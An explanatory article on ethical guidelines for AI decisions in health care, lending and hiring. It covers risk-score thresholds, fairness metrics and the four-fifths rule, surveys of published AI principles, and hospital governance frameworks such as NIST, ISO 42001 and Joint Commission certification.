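# Ethical guidelines for AI decisions in health care, lending and hiring

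## How AI enters decisions about care, credit and jobs

Ethical guidelines for AI decisions set out how hospitals, insurers, lenders and employers should use AI when they decide who gets treatment, credit or work. Most ask that these decisions be fair, that people can find out how they were made, and that someone is accountable for them. Many of the systems they cover are fairly simple statistical models that compute a number from a person's records, and some of these are decades old. Such models are now common in US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About 87% of the hospitals that had it used it to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up.

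Responsibility for such a system usually falls on the developer, which builds it, and the deployer, which is the hospital, insurer, lender or employer that uses it on people. Sometimes one organisation is both. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 80% used models from the vendor of their record system and 50% used their own models, so many used both kinds.

### A hospital risk score

Patients with several serious illnesses need more nursing time and more appointments than most clinics can give. Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for a small share of these patients and use a model to choose who gets in. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had rare access to one such model for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). It was a commercial product, and by industry estimates models of its type score roughly 200 million Americans a year.

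The model used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year to calculate a score, the number that a model gives a person. The health system then applied two thresholds, the cut-offs that turn a score into a decision. It automatically listed patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it alerted their doctors, supplied some background data and asked whether they would benefit. It took no action for patients below the 55th percentile.

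The deployer, not the model, sets the threshold. *Pharmacoinformatics-enabled Interventions Improved Care Coordination and Identified Pharmacy-Related Safety Issues* describes a programme for Medicare patients that set its threshold at a risk score of 78% after weighing the patients' risk, the likely benefit and the number of patients its care managers could handle. Other thresholds are set more by custom. Hospitals commonly treat a patient as high-risk when the LACE index, a points score for the chance of readmission, is above 10, though the evidence for that cut-off is mixed, according to *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*.

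Two earlier choices matter as much. The first is what the model predicts. Obermeyer and colleagues' model forecast spending because claims record what care cost, not how much care a person needed. Spending was a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for need, and it is a poor one for any group that gets less care when equally ill. The second choice is whose records go into the model. SCORE2, a European calculator of heart-disease risk, performs worse in the Netherlands for poorer people and people of non-Dutch origin, and *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* relays advice that doctors also use their own judgement for those patients.

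### A credit model

Suppose someone asks a bank for a $10,000 loan. The bank pulls the applicant's credit file, which lists past payments, current debts and recent credit applications, and adds the applicant's income. A model fitted to data on earlier borrowers uses this information to estimate the probability that the applicant will default, which is often converted into a point score.

A bank can calculate its approval threshold from its own gains and losses, without counting the borrower's losses. Say it gains $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $9,000 on one that goes bad. With a default probability of p, it breaks even when p × 9,000 = (1 − p) × 1,000, which gives p = 0.10. It approves applicants below 10% and refuses those above. If it charges more interest, so that a repaid loan brings in $2,000, the break-even point rises to about 18%. One lender can therefore approve an applicant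 whom another refuses, even if both use the same score.

Banks commonly use a model's score to decide clear loan applications automatically and send those with scores in the middle band to an underwriter. For the automatic cases, the bank's managers made the human decision months earlier, when they approved the model and its cut-off.

### A tool that ranks résumés

Suppose 400 people apply for a job. Software extracts jobs, dates, degrees and skills from each résumé, scores each résumé for fit, and sorts the list. A recruiter reads from the top and stops after forty, having found enough people to interview. That stopping point becomes the cutoff, although nobody chose it in advance. A manager approves the final hire, but quite possibly nobody approves the rejection of the 360 applicants the recruiter didn't reach.

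US regulators considered this use of scores long before AI. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the federal ban on job discrimination. Its *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* distinguishes between using scores to screen out people unlikely to manage the job, to sort applicants into groups, and to rank them. Ranking relies most heavily on the score because it treats small differences as real. The guidelines therefore warn that evidence good enough for a pass/fail test may be too weak to support a ranking, according to the text in the online edition of US federal regulations, eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*.

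### Where language models differ

The hospital and credit models are statistical scores in a strict sense. The developer picks a list of inputs and one outcome, then fits the model to past cases in which the outcome is known. Anyone with the records can check the result, for example by seeing whether about 10% of the people given a 10% chance of default did default.

A language model is a network that developers train on a very large body of writing to continue text, and then tune to follow instructions. Given a job advertisement, a résumé and a request for a mark out of ten, it will produce a mark. That mark is not tied to any outcome unless someone does extra work. For example, an employer cannot treat a seven as a 70% chance of anything until it has collected results for applicants marked seven. The inputs are also open-ended. They can include the applicant's name, a church group, a two-year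 gap and a turn of phrase, and rewording the request can change the mark. In return, the deployer gets a system that can handle doctors' notes, covering letters or a borrower's account of a missed payment, most of whose content is lost when a system accepts only a fixed list of inputs.

These systems are spreading quickly. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals were early adopters of generative AI (which includes language models) in their record systems, according to TechTarget's *Survey*, a news report on a study in *JAMA Network Open*.

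### Four outcomes and their rates

A yes-or-no prediction has four possible outcomes. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 loan applicants would default, and a model flags 150 of the 1,000 as likely defaulters.

| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 60 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) |
| Model does not flag | 40 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags, here 90 of 900, also 10%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, here 40 of 100, or 40%. These rates are easy to confuse with the share of flagged people who would default, which is 60 of 150, also 40%. A model with a false positive rate of only 10% can still be wrong about most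 of the people it flags, because few people default. A stricter cut-off would catch more defaulters but also turn away more good payers.

A lender never has the figures for the whole table, because it learns how a loan turned out only if it made the loan. Its records cannot show that 90 of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Employers likewise do not learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed. A hospital can learn more by continuing to observe the patients it did not select.

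Calibration concerns the score itself, before any threshold is applied. A score is calibrated if people given the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. Obermeyer and colleagues write this for White and Black patients as E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B], which means that at a given score R, the average outcome Y is the same in both groups. A score may be calibrated for one choice of Y, such as cost, but badly miscalibrated for another, such as illness. When base rates differ between groups, a score generally cannot satisfy every such measure of fairness at once.

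### What a mistake costs in each field

In the hospital case, a high score helps a patient get a place in a care programme. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes these programmes as "capacity constrained". The more harmful error is therefore a false negative, where a very sick patient gets only ordinary care and may never know that a list existed. A false positive does little harm to the patient selected but takes up a place. Doing without a model would not remove the problem. Shadmi and Freund (2013), in *Targeting patients for multimorbid care management interventions*, compared algorithms with referral by doctors and with patient surveys, and concluded that each can select unfairly; doctors, for instance, may be more attentive to patients they know well. In some other medical uses, being flagged is what harms the patient, as when an insurer uses a model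 to refuse payment for a treatment.

Credit is less simple, because both errors can hurt the applicant. A false positive denies a loan to someone who would have repaid it. A false negative gives a loan to someone who cannot afford it, and the borrower may then face fees, a damaged credit record or, with a mortgage, the loss of their home. Approving more people from a disadvantaged group therefore does not always help them. However, a bank with enough money to lend can approve one applicant without rejecting another.

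Hiring is usually a contest. An employer with one post can hire only one applicant, so whatever moves one person up the list moves another down. An applicant's score matters less than who else applied that week. Corrections for group differences cause the most argument in hiring because there is nearly always an identifiable person who loses by them.

### Fairness, transparency and accountability

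Fairness concerns whether a person would have done better if they belonged to another group. Some people take it to mean that the system should ignore race, sex and similar traits. Others compare results, looking at whether groups get the benefit equally often or suffer errors equally often. A guideline that only requires "fair" decisions doesn't specify which of these it means. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI had checked at least some of their models for bias, and 57% had checked all or most, but these figures don't show what each hospital counted as bias.

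Transparency lets people find out whether a system played a part in a decision about them and what counted against them. Applicants want a short reason they can use. A hospital buying a model needs to know what it predicts and whose records the developer used to build it. Regulators and researchers may need the data, but they seldom get it because most large-scale systems are proprietary. Outsiders have to infer how these systems work from their outputs.

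Accountability means that someone has to answer for a decision and someone can put it right. In three-quarters of the hospitals surveyed, more than one body was accountable for evaluating predictive AI; 66% named a dedicated committee and 60% named heads of department. Chang and colleagues liken this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. Having several bodies check may well catch more faults. The survey asked about evaluating models, not answering complaints, so it doesn't show whom a patient should contact. Many guidelines rely on human review, in which a person checks the system's recommendation and can change it. The doctor who considers a patient above the 55th percentile is doing human review, but patients above the 97th are listed automatically, with no human review at that step.

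### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral rule burdens one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. A credit model that uses race as an input raises a disparate treatment problem. Removing race addresses that problem, but if the model still uses postcode, and postcode closely correlates with race, the gap in approval rates between racial groups may barely change.

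The idea of disparate impact grew out of a dispute about job tests. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 let employers use professionally developed ability tests that were not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". Some employers concluded that any professionally developed test was legal as long as they did not intend to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court rejected that reading and held that a practice that excludes minorities is illegal, regardless of intent, unless business necessity justifies it.

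Enforcers then had to decide how large a gap should concern them. In 1971, California's fair employment commission convened a panel of 32 professionals, which settled on an 80% test that the state published in 1972. Federal agencies had two competing sets of guidelines for some years, until four agencies agreed on a single set in 1978 that included California's 80% figure.

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If 60 of 200 men (30%) and 20 of 100 women (20%) pass a screening, the ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67. Federal enforcers generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the EEOC called this a "rule of thumb" and said it is not a legal definition of discrimination. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged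 a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are very small. For example, if an employer hires two of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio is also 0.67, but one more hire would close the gap.

An employer whose ratio is too low can change the procedure or justify it, usually by showing that its scores correlate with job performance. The employer should also look for another method that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap between groups, which later writers call a less discriminatory alternative. The ratio alone is a weak test because it compares groups' success rates without measuring whether the right people were selected. A tool that drew names at random from a large pool would almost certainly pass.

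### Kinds of guideline

The word "guideline" covers documents that differ widely in how binding they are. Principles are the most general. In them, a government, company or international body declares that AI should be fair or respect human dignity, usually without saying who must do what. Professional codes bind members of a profession, so a doctor who breaks one may face a disciplinary panel of colleagues. An internal policy is an organisation's instruction to its own staff, for instance that no model goes live until a committee has seen its error rates by sex and race. Voluntary standards set out a method that any organisation may adopt, such as the well-known AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Law differs from all of these because a court or regulator can enforce it against an organisation that never agreed to it.

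The 1978 document falls between these kinds. It is called guidelines, draws on psychologists' professional testing standards, and sets out how agencies will enforce a statute. Its future is in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. If they are rescinded, employers would lose an official method of defending a test. But National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that the ban on disparate impact is in Title VII itself, and that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce it.

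## What the published guidelines say

Governments, companies and professional bodies published many of their AI guidelines in the late 2010s, and researchers soon began collecting them to see how far they agreed. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) assembled what was for years the largest such collection, with 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016.

### Eleven principles from 84 documents

No single database of AI guidelines existed, so Jobin and colleagues searched in stages. They found 27 documents through four web pages that list guidelines and 28 more through Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles". The references in those documents led to another 17, and the team found 12 more by watching for new releases until 23 April 2019. They accepted documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, and two then sorted the tags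 into eleven principles. Five of these principles appear in more than half of the documents.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the ideas the team grouped under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, diversity, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
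| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, and the right-hand column suggests that some of the agreement comes from grouping different demands under one principle. A document counts towards justice and fairness if it calls for wider access to AI or for redress for people whom a system has wronged, although a bank could easily provide either without the other.

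The documents differ much more in their details. On transparency, some issuers want companies to disclose source code, while others want to know a system's limits or who is legally responsible for it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly propose audits, and companies mostly propose technical solutions. Companies mention discrimination much less often than fairness or bias. Issuers rarely define responsibility. Different issuers assign it to developers, designers, "institutions" or "industry", and they disagree about whether an AI system could be accountable.

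Some recommendations conflict. Larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, for example, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their own data. Jobin and colleagues found no clear guidance in the documents on which principle should take priority.

### A larger collection with the same gaps

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, repeated the exercise with 200 documents from 37 countries, this time including documents in Spanish and Portuguese. They sorted the contents into 17 principles. The most common were much the same as before, with the addition of reliability and safety, which 78% of the documents mention.

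Including more documents added little geographic range. The United States (58), the United Kingdom (24) and Germany (20) produced just over half of them. China produced 11, India one and all of Africa one. The team attributes this partly to its method, because it could not read Chinese and searched only for guideline-type documents. A count of AI guidelines leaves out, for example, the data protection or privacy laws that 17 of the 55 African Union states had.

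Only 2% of the documents offered practical tools, such as a self-assessment survey or software for reducing bias. About 98% contained non-binding guidance and 4.5% proposed binding rules; some did both. Even among government documents, only 18.7% proposed binding rules, so the low overall figure is not simply due to companies and charities being unable to pass laws. Nearly two-thirds of the sample dates from 2017 to 2019, before the main statutes on AI.

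Governments mentioned transparency most often (in 89.5% of their documents), companies reliability (87.5%) and civil-society groups fairness (88.2%). Definitions of fairness also varied. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, linked it to AI that provides "socio-economic opportunities for all", while New Zealand's AI Forum defined it as AI systems not unjustly harming people. A bank whose accurate model rejected nearly every applicant from a poor district might well meet the AI Forum's definition but not the Internet Society's.

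More recent reviewers have put less effort into counting principles. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) compares the earlier reviews, which each covered between 6 and 84 documents and found three to ten shared principles. Every list includes fairness or justice, but the number of principles evidently depends on who sorts them. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) takes Jobin and colleagues' eleven principles as given and gathers the measures that computing researchers have proposed for testing systems against them. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) examines the ethics tools and trust marks in a catalogue kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The paper starts from a complaint that critics also made in 2019, that many guidelines are too abstract to carry out.

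### Documents written for one sector

A guideline for a single sector should be more specific than a general one, because its writers know which decisions it covers and whom they affect. Three sets of these guidelines are useful to compare.

The World Health Organization (WHO) published six principles for AI in health in 2021, covering autonomy, well-being and safety, transparency, responsibility, equity and sustainability. In January 2024 it added *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, on large multi-modal models. These systems can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images, and produce varied outputs. Other health bodies have written their own documents. *AI Through Ethical Lenses* (Arbelaez Ossa, Milford and colleagues, 2024) compared eight documents, including WHO's from 2021. The shortest is two pages long and WHO's is 114.

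In finance, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, released fourteen principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) in November 2018. Most are a single sentence, and FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy* reprints them all.

The main US documents on hiring come from two bodies. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, which represents the psychologists who design and study job tests, issued recommendations on AI-based assessments in January 2023. The EEOC published a document on disability in 2022 and a companion in May 2023 explaining how its 1978 guidelines on selection tests apply to software.

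#### Fairness

WHO's equity principle is that AI for health should be open to the widest possible range of people, whatever their income, sex, ethnicity or disability. The aim is clear, but a hospital could not use it to decide whether to equalise places in care programmes, errors or health outcomes between groups.

Under FEAT, a firm should not systematically disadvantage any individual or group through AI "unless these decisions can be justified". A firm also needs a justification for using personal attributes as inputs. A lender could therefore use a trait such as sex if it had a good enough reason, whereas in US law this would raise a disparate treatment problem. None of the fourteen principles defines what counts as a justification. One lender might cite a group's higher default rate, and another might think that rate an insufficient reason because past discrimination helped to cause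 it, but both could claim to follow FEAT.

The hiring documents are the most specific. In a 2023 document, the EEOC applied the four-fifths rule of thumb to algorithms and warned that an employer might be liable if it passed over a less discriminatory algorithm during development. The psychologists recommend that scores be fair and unbiased, relate clearly to the job, predict performance and stay consistent when a candidate retakes the test. An outsider with the data could check most of these. The hiring documents are probably this specific in large part because people had argued over job tests for decades before AI.

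#### Transparency

The three sectors' documents call for disclosure to different audiences. WHO wants developers and health bodies to publish enough information for public debate before they design or deploy a system. FEAT focuses more on individual customers, who should get a clear explanation, if they ask, of what data the firm used, how the data affected the decision and what consequences the decision may have. The applicant refused a $10,000 loan could therefore learn that several recent credit applications had counted against them. FEAT also recommends that firms tell customers in general terms that they use AI, but the stated reason, "to increase public confidence", gives firms more reason to disclose good news than bad.

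On openness, the psychologists recommend that developers document every step so that others can verify it. This is mainly for auditors and is of little use to job applicants. The EEOC's disability document was more useful to applicants because it encouraged employers to explain in plain language which traits a tool measures, how it measures them and how to ask for an accommodation.

#### Accountability

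FEAT makes a firm accountable for the models it buys as well as those it builds. The EEOC similarly advised employers that they could be responsible for a discriminatory test even if an outside vendor had designed it. Under FEAT, someone with authority inside the firm should approve each use of a model, and customers should be able to ask about a decision, appeal against it and have it reviewed. The reviewer should take account of any relevant, verified information that the customer supplies. But FEAT sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require a person to carry it out.

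The health documents leave larger gaps. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues found that a policy from the United Arab Emirates calls for verifiable and explainable AI without indicating who should ensure it. Joint principles from the US, Canadian and British device regulators mention a human in the loop without describing who that is. Under WHO's fuller 2021 guidance, patients and community groups can hold both companies and governments to account. Its 2024 guidance gives governments "the primary responsibility" for setting standards, according to Baker McKenzie's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance* (2024). UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* lists some ways to do this, such as offering developers public computing power and data on condition that they follow ethical principles. Such offers give governments real influence over developers,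 though a poor country may not be able to afford them. None of these documents gives individual hospitals practical instructions. Newer guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, aims to fill that gap.

The EEOC's AI guidance on hiring was specific, but the agency removed it from its website in January 2025, within days of the change of US administration. The removal needed no vote in Congress because the guidance had never been law. Employers' duties under Title VII stayed the same, but employers no longer had the regulator's current account of how those duties apply to software.

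### Why principles might work in medicine and not in AI

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) treats the widespread agreement on principles as a reason for caution. Many AI guidelines borrow from medical ethics, whose four classic principles are respect for autonomy, doing good, justice and avoiding harm. An expert group appointed by the European Commission, for example, chose autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Mittelstadt argues that such principles influence doctors because medicine has supporting institutions that AI development lacks.

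Doctors and patients both want the patient to be healthy, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. A private AI developer owes its main fiduciary duty to its shareholders. Medicine has also had a long time to learn from its failures. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, and the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed terrible abuses of research subjects. Hospitals have learned through ethics committees, precedents and peer review how to turn a word like "autonomy" into everyday rules. A doctor who breaks the rules can face a malpractice suit or lose their licence, while a software engineer expelled from a professional body can usually go on working.

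The argument holds even if developers mean well. Fairness is an "essentially contested concept", meaning that reasonable people disagree about what it requires. Someone has to turn the word into a norm and the norm into a design requirement, and each step involves a new moral choice that agreement on the word does not justify. So two companies can sign the same principles and build systems that treat the same applicant differently.

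Mittelstadt does not claim that principles have fully succeeded even in medicine. His proposals include licensing the developers of high-risk systems, studying real commercial systems case by case, and judging businesses as well as individual engineers.

### Vague agreement as a first step

The best defense of vague agreement is that it still gives people somewhere to start. *From What to How* (2019) accepts that the consensus is fragile and that the gap between principles and practice is large, but argues that people from different backgrounds would find it harder to design AI together without a common framework. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) goes further. It agrees that the principles are vague, but proposes that a company's internal auditors use the company's declared principles as a standard and check each system against them before release. On this view, a public promise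 of fairness is useful because it lets an auditor ask what the company meant by it.

Singapore is a good test of this reply because its regulator kept developing its guidance after announcing the FEAT principles in 2018. The announcement, republished by Mondo Visione, called FEAT "a significant first step". Gradient Institute's *Monetary Authority of Singapore* calls the properties the principles describe "aspirational". The institute is a research group that helped develop methods for applying them. In 2022 an industry consortium led by the regulator published methods for assessing systems against FEAT, including one in which firms define their fairness objectives. It also released free software that automates some of the measurements. The regulator consulted on fuller guidelines in November 2025 and published a toolkit in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*.

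The final guidelines came out on 7 October 2026. They cover every financial institution and every kind of AI, though Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) notes that firms may tailor their approach to their risks. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms remain accountable for AI that third parties develop or run for them. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives October 2027 as the start date for the requirements on oversight and risk management. It gives October 2028 for those on controls over a system's life cycle, so the guidelines will apply in full ten years after the principles.

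This supports the first-step view, but it also supports part of Mittelstadt's. The regulator that wrote FEAT also licenses and supervises the firms that use it, so the firms had reason to expect that someone would eventually check whether they followed it. Most organizations that issue AI principles have no such power. Singapore might also have written its 2026 guidelines without FEAT.

The sector documents suggest that Mittelstadt's four conditions need not occur together. A lender and a loan applicant share no aim comparable to a patient's health, and an employer owes a rejected applicant no fiduciary duty. Yet FEAT gives customers a way to appeal, and the hiring documents contain tests an outsider could run. Methods and enforcement seem to matter more here than common purpose. Health care has the oldest professional ethics of the three fields, but several of its AI documents don't specify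 who must act. This is probably because a doctor's duties do not automatically extend to the company that built the risk score or the manager who chose the threshold. A patient whose score is too low for the programme may never see the doctor who owes them those duties.

### From documents to conduct

Researchers who compare documents can establish what an organisation promised and how clearly, but not what happened in practice. For example, they cannot tell how many Singaporean banks have explained a refusal to a customer who asked, or whether any employer dropped a hiring tool because of the EEOC's 2023 advice. A firm may test its models carefully without publishing any principles, or publish excellent principles and do nothing else.

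Claims that guidelines have no effect need the same caution. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports little evidence that guidelines have meaningfully changed how developers design AI, but it cites Mittelstadt's 2019 paper for this and adds no new measurement. Mittelstadt's evidence on conduct is mostly about older codes of ethics. One study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour at work. Codes had an effect where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

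## How organisations write a guideline and put it to work

An organisation that wants its staff to follow a guideline has to turn it into tasks assigned to particular people, with deadlines. Advice on how to do this has become fairly uniform. The organisation lists its AI systems, ranks them by risk and gives each one an owner. It decides what to measure and how bad a result it will tolerate, then tests each system before use and records the findings. Once a system is running, staff monitor it, hear appeals and report incidents. Deciding how bad a result to tolerate is usually the hardest step, and the best-known frameworks leave it to the organisation.

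### The steps in a hospital

Deciding what to list takes judgement because many ordinary products now contain AI. Ken Grubbs of the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, told the trade publication Healthcare Dive that hospitals should keep a registry of the AI products they use and track changes to them. William Walders, also of the Joint Commission, had heard people ask whether AI in hospital washing machines needed review. He thought it didn't, because a washing machine makes no clinical decisions, but left each hospital to decide which products to review.

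Ranking AI systems by risk lets a hospital focus most of its effort on those that could do the most harm. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which has more than 3,000 members, including health systems, patient groups and technology companies, offers a free tool for this. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) describes eleven factors that staff rate as low, medium or high risk. For distance from the patient, they rate back-office software as low, appointment scheduling as medium and anything that informs a clinician's judgement as high. For human review, they rate a system as low risk if an expert always checks its output before anyone acts on it, medium if the check is optional and high if nobody checks.

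The care-management score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied shows how rough such ratings are. Doctors reviewed patients in the middle band, so that band would count as low risk, but nobody reviewed the lowest scorers, who would include any very sick patient the model had badly underrated. A hospital would notice this only if it rated the system by its least-reviewed group. The scale also relies on reviewers catching errors, which experiments on human review call into question.

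Each system then needs an owner. *Responsible AI by Design*, a set of university lecture notes, says that an organisation has a governance process but no accountability if nobody can name one person responsible for a consequential decision. By that standard, the many hospitals that share responsibility among several committees still have to choose someone who can launch or withdraw a model.

CHAI recommends testing in stages. The hospital first checks the system on local data, then runs a "silent" evaluation, in which the model scores current patients but staff don't act on the scores, so the test doesn't affect anyone's care. This can expose problems that a vendor's own tests would miss, such as a local clinic recording diagnoses differently. A small pilot follows. Staff record the results, along with who approved the launch and on what evidence. Many hospitals also ask the vendor for a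 model card, a standard summary of what a model is for, how the developer tested it and where it performs badly.

Testing has to continue after launch because the mix of patients changes, record-keeping changes and vendors update their models. People also need a way to challenge results, and staff need somewhere to report systems that have caused or nearly caused harm. Hospitals can add AI incidents to the reporting systems they already use for drug errors and falls. Appeals are harder to add because patients can only contest scores they know about.

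### What NIST and ISO each contribute

Two general frameworks underlie much of this advice. One is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary resource that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for organisations of any size in any sector. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. The other three apply to a particular system: "map" means working out its context and risks, "measure" means testing for those risks, and "manage" means acting on the results. The framework also lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, including validity, safety, privacy and fairness "with harmful biases managed".

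This gives a hospital's lawyers, doctors and engineers a shared vocabulary and a sensible order of work. Because the framework is meant for every use of AI, it can't set a maximum gap in approval rates for lenders. Its treatment of fairness can also change with politics. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, as well as to misinformation and climate change. In December 2026 NIST released a draft successor for public comment, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" (NIST, 2026), which keeps the four functions. SI stands for super intelligence.

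ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, is a standard for management systems. Davies (2024) explains in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* that any organisation that wants certification must follow its clauses. These cover impact assessments, internal audits, reviews by senior management and corrective action when something falls short, according to ISO/IEC's catalogue entry, *Information technology*. Compared with NIST's approach, the standard mainly adds a routine that an outside auditor can check. A bank could show the auditor that it assesses every credit model, holds its reviews on schedule and follows up on failures. The auditor would be certifying this routine, so a certified bank could still set a very loose limit on unequal refusals.

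### Guidance, playbooks and a certificate for US hospitals

US hospitals now have a fuller set of documents than most employers or lenders. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* on 17 September 2025, according to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*. The guidance sets out seven elements. The Joint Commission had surveyed the hospitals it accredits and reviewed existing frameworks, including NIST's.

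| Element | What a hospital should do |
|---|---|
| Policies and governance | Set up formal oversight led by someone with technical expertise, and keep the board informed |
| Privacy and transparency | Protect patient data, and tell patients "when appropriate" that AI directly affects their care |
| Data security | Encrypt data, restrict access, and limit by contract what vendors may do with it |
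| Quality monitoring | Ask vendors how they tested a tool, then check its performance locally and repeatedly |
| Incident reporting | Report safety events voluntarily and confidentially to an independent body |
| Risk and bias assessment | Find out whether the tool suits the hospital's own patients, before launch and afterwards |
| Education and training | Train staff on each tool they use and on its limits |

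The guidance covers tools for scheduling, billing and insurance approval as well as diagnosis, so it applies to many decisions about access to care that patients never see. It is much firmer on process than on results. Hospitals should look for bias "when possible", but the guidance sets no numerical limit on how much is acceptable. None of the seven elements gives patients a way to appeal, which Singapore's principles for banks had offered customers seven years earlier.

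CHAI followed with eight playbooks on 27 May 2026. More than 150 people working on AI in health care contributed to them, according to CHAI (2026). They cover policy, organisational structure, resources, the life cycle of a system, risk assessment, data, outside vendors and training. They add practical material that the guidance lacked, such as an intake questionnaire for new tools, a worksheet for drafting a policy and sample contract terms from two large health systems. The contract terms could matter a good deal to a small clinic, which may find a bias problem and be unable to do much about it if it has no right to audit the vendor or leave the contract.

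In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists five areas that it covers:

- governance
- data management
- reducing risk and bias
- monitoring and validation
- transparency, education and training

Assessors may, for example, check whether a hospital has written down which uses of AI it permits and prohibits, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) points out that they don't assess individual products or whether a hospital uses AI for an appropriate purpose. A certified hospital has therefore shown that it has a process for finding bias, but a patient can't infer from this that any particular score is unbiased.

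The Joint Commission deliberately left the details open. It considered prescribing who should sit on a governance committee, but Walders told Healthcare Dive that in some small hospitals the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler. A rule requiring seven specialists would exclude those hospitals. But with this flexibility, two certified hospitals may hold their tools to very different standards.

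Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey system with 18 hospitals, received the first certificate and announced it in July. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) says that it evaluates its tools for bias and monitors them, but its announcement gives no results for any tool. Healthcare Dive reported that certification took three weeks, while the system's own governance framework had been in use for four years. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether certification improves hospitals, and hospitals that had to change something to pass will provide better evidence.

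### Turning "fair" into a clause that can be tested

Suppose a hospital's policy says that "the screening tool must be fair". The tool works like the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, and passes over patients who score too low for either enrolment or a doctor's review. Nobody could show that the hospital had broken so vague a policy. A testable version might read:

> Before the tool goes live, and every year afterwards, the director of care management will calculate the share of high-need patients (those with at least four active chronic conditions) whom the tool passes over, separately for Black and White patients. Each group must contain at least 400 high-need patients. If the two shares differ by more than five percentage points, the hospital will not launch the tool. If the tool is already in use, the hospital will return to referral by doctors within 14 days and continue with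 it until a new test meets the limit.

The original sentence settled none of the details. The hospital had to make at least eight choices, and all of them have reasonable alternatives.

| Choice | In this clause | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of need | Four active chronic conditions | Emergency admissions in the next year |
| Error to compare | Sick patients passed over | Healthier patients who take up places |
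| Groups | Black and White patients | Groups by income, language or disability |
| Limit | Five percentage points | Two points, or a ratio like the four-fifths rule |
| Sample size | 400 high-need patients per group | 1,600 per group |
| Owner | Director of care management | Someone outside the programme |
| Timing | Before launch, then yearly | After every vendor update as well |
| Consequence | Return to doctors' referrals | Keep the tool and change its threshold |

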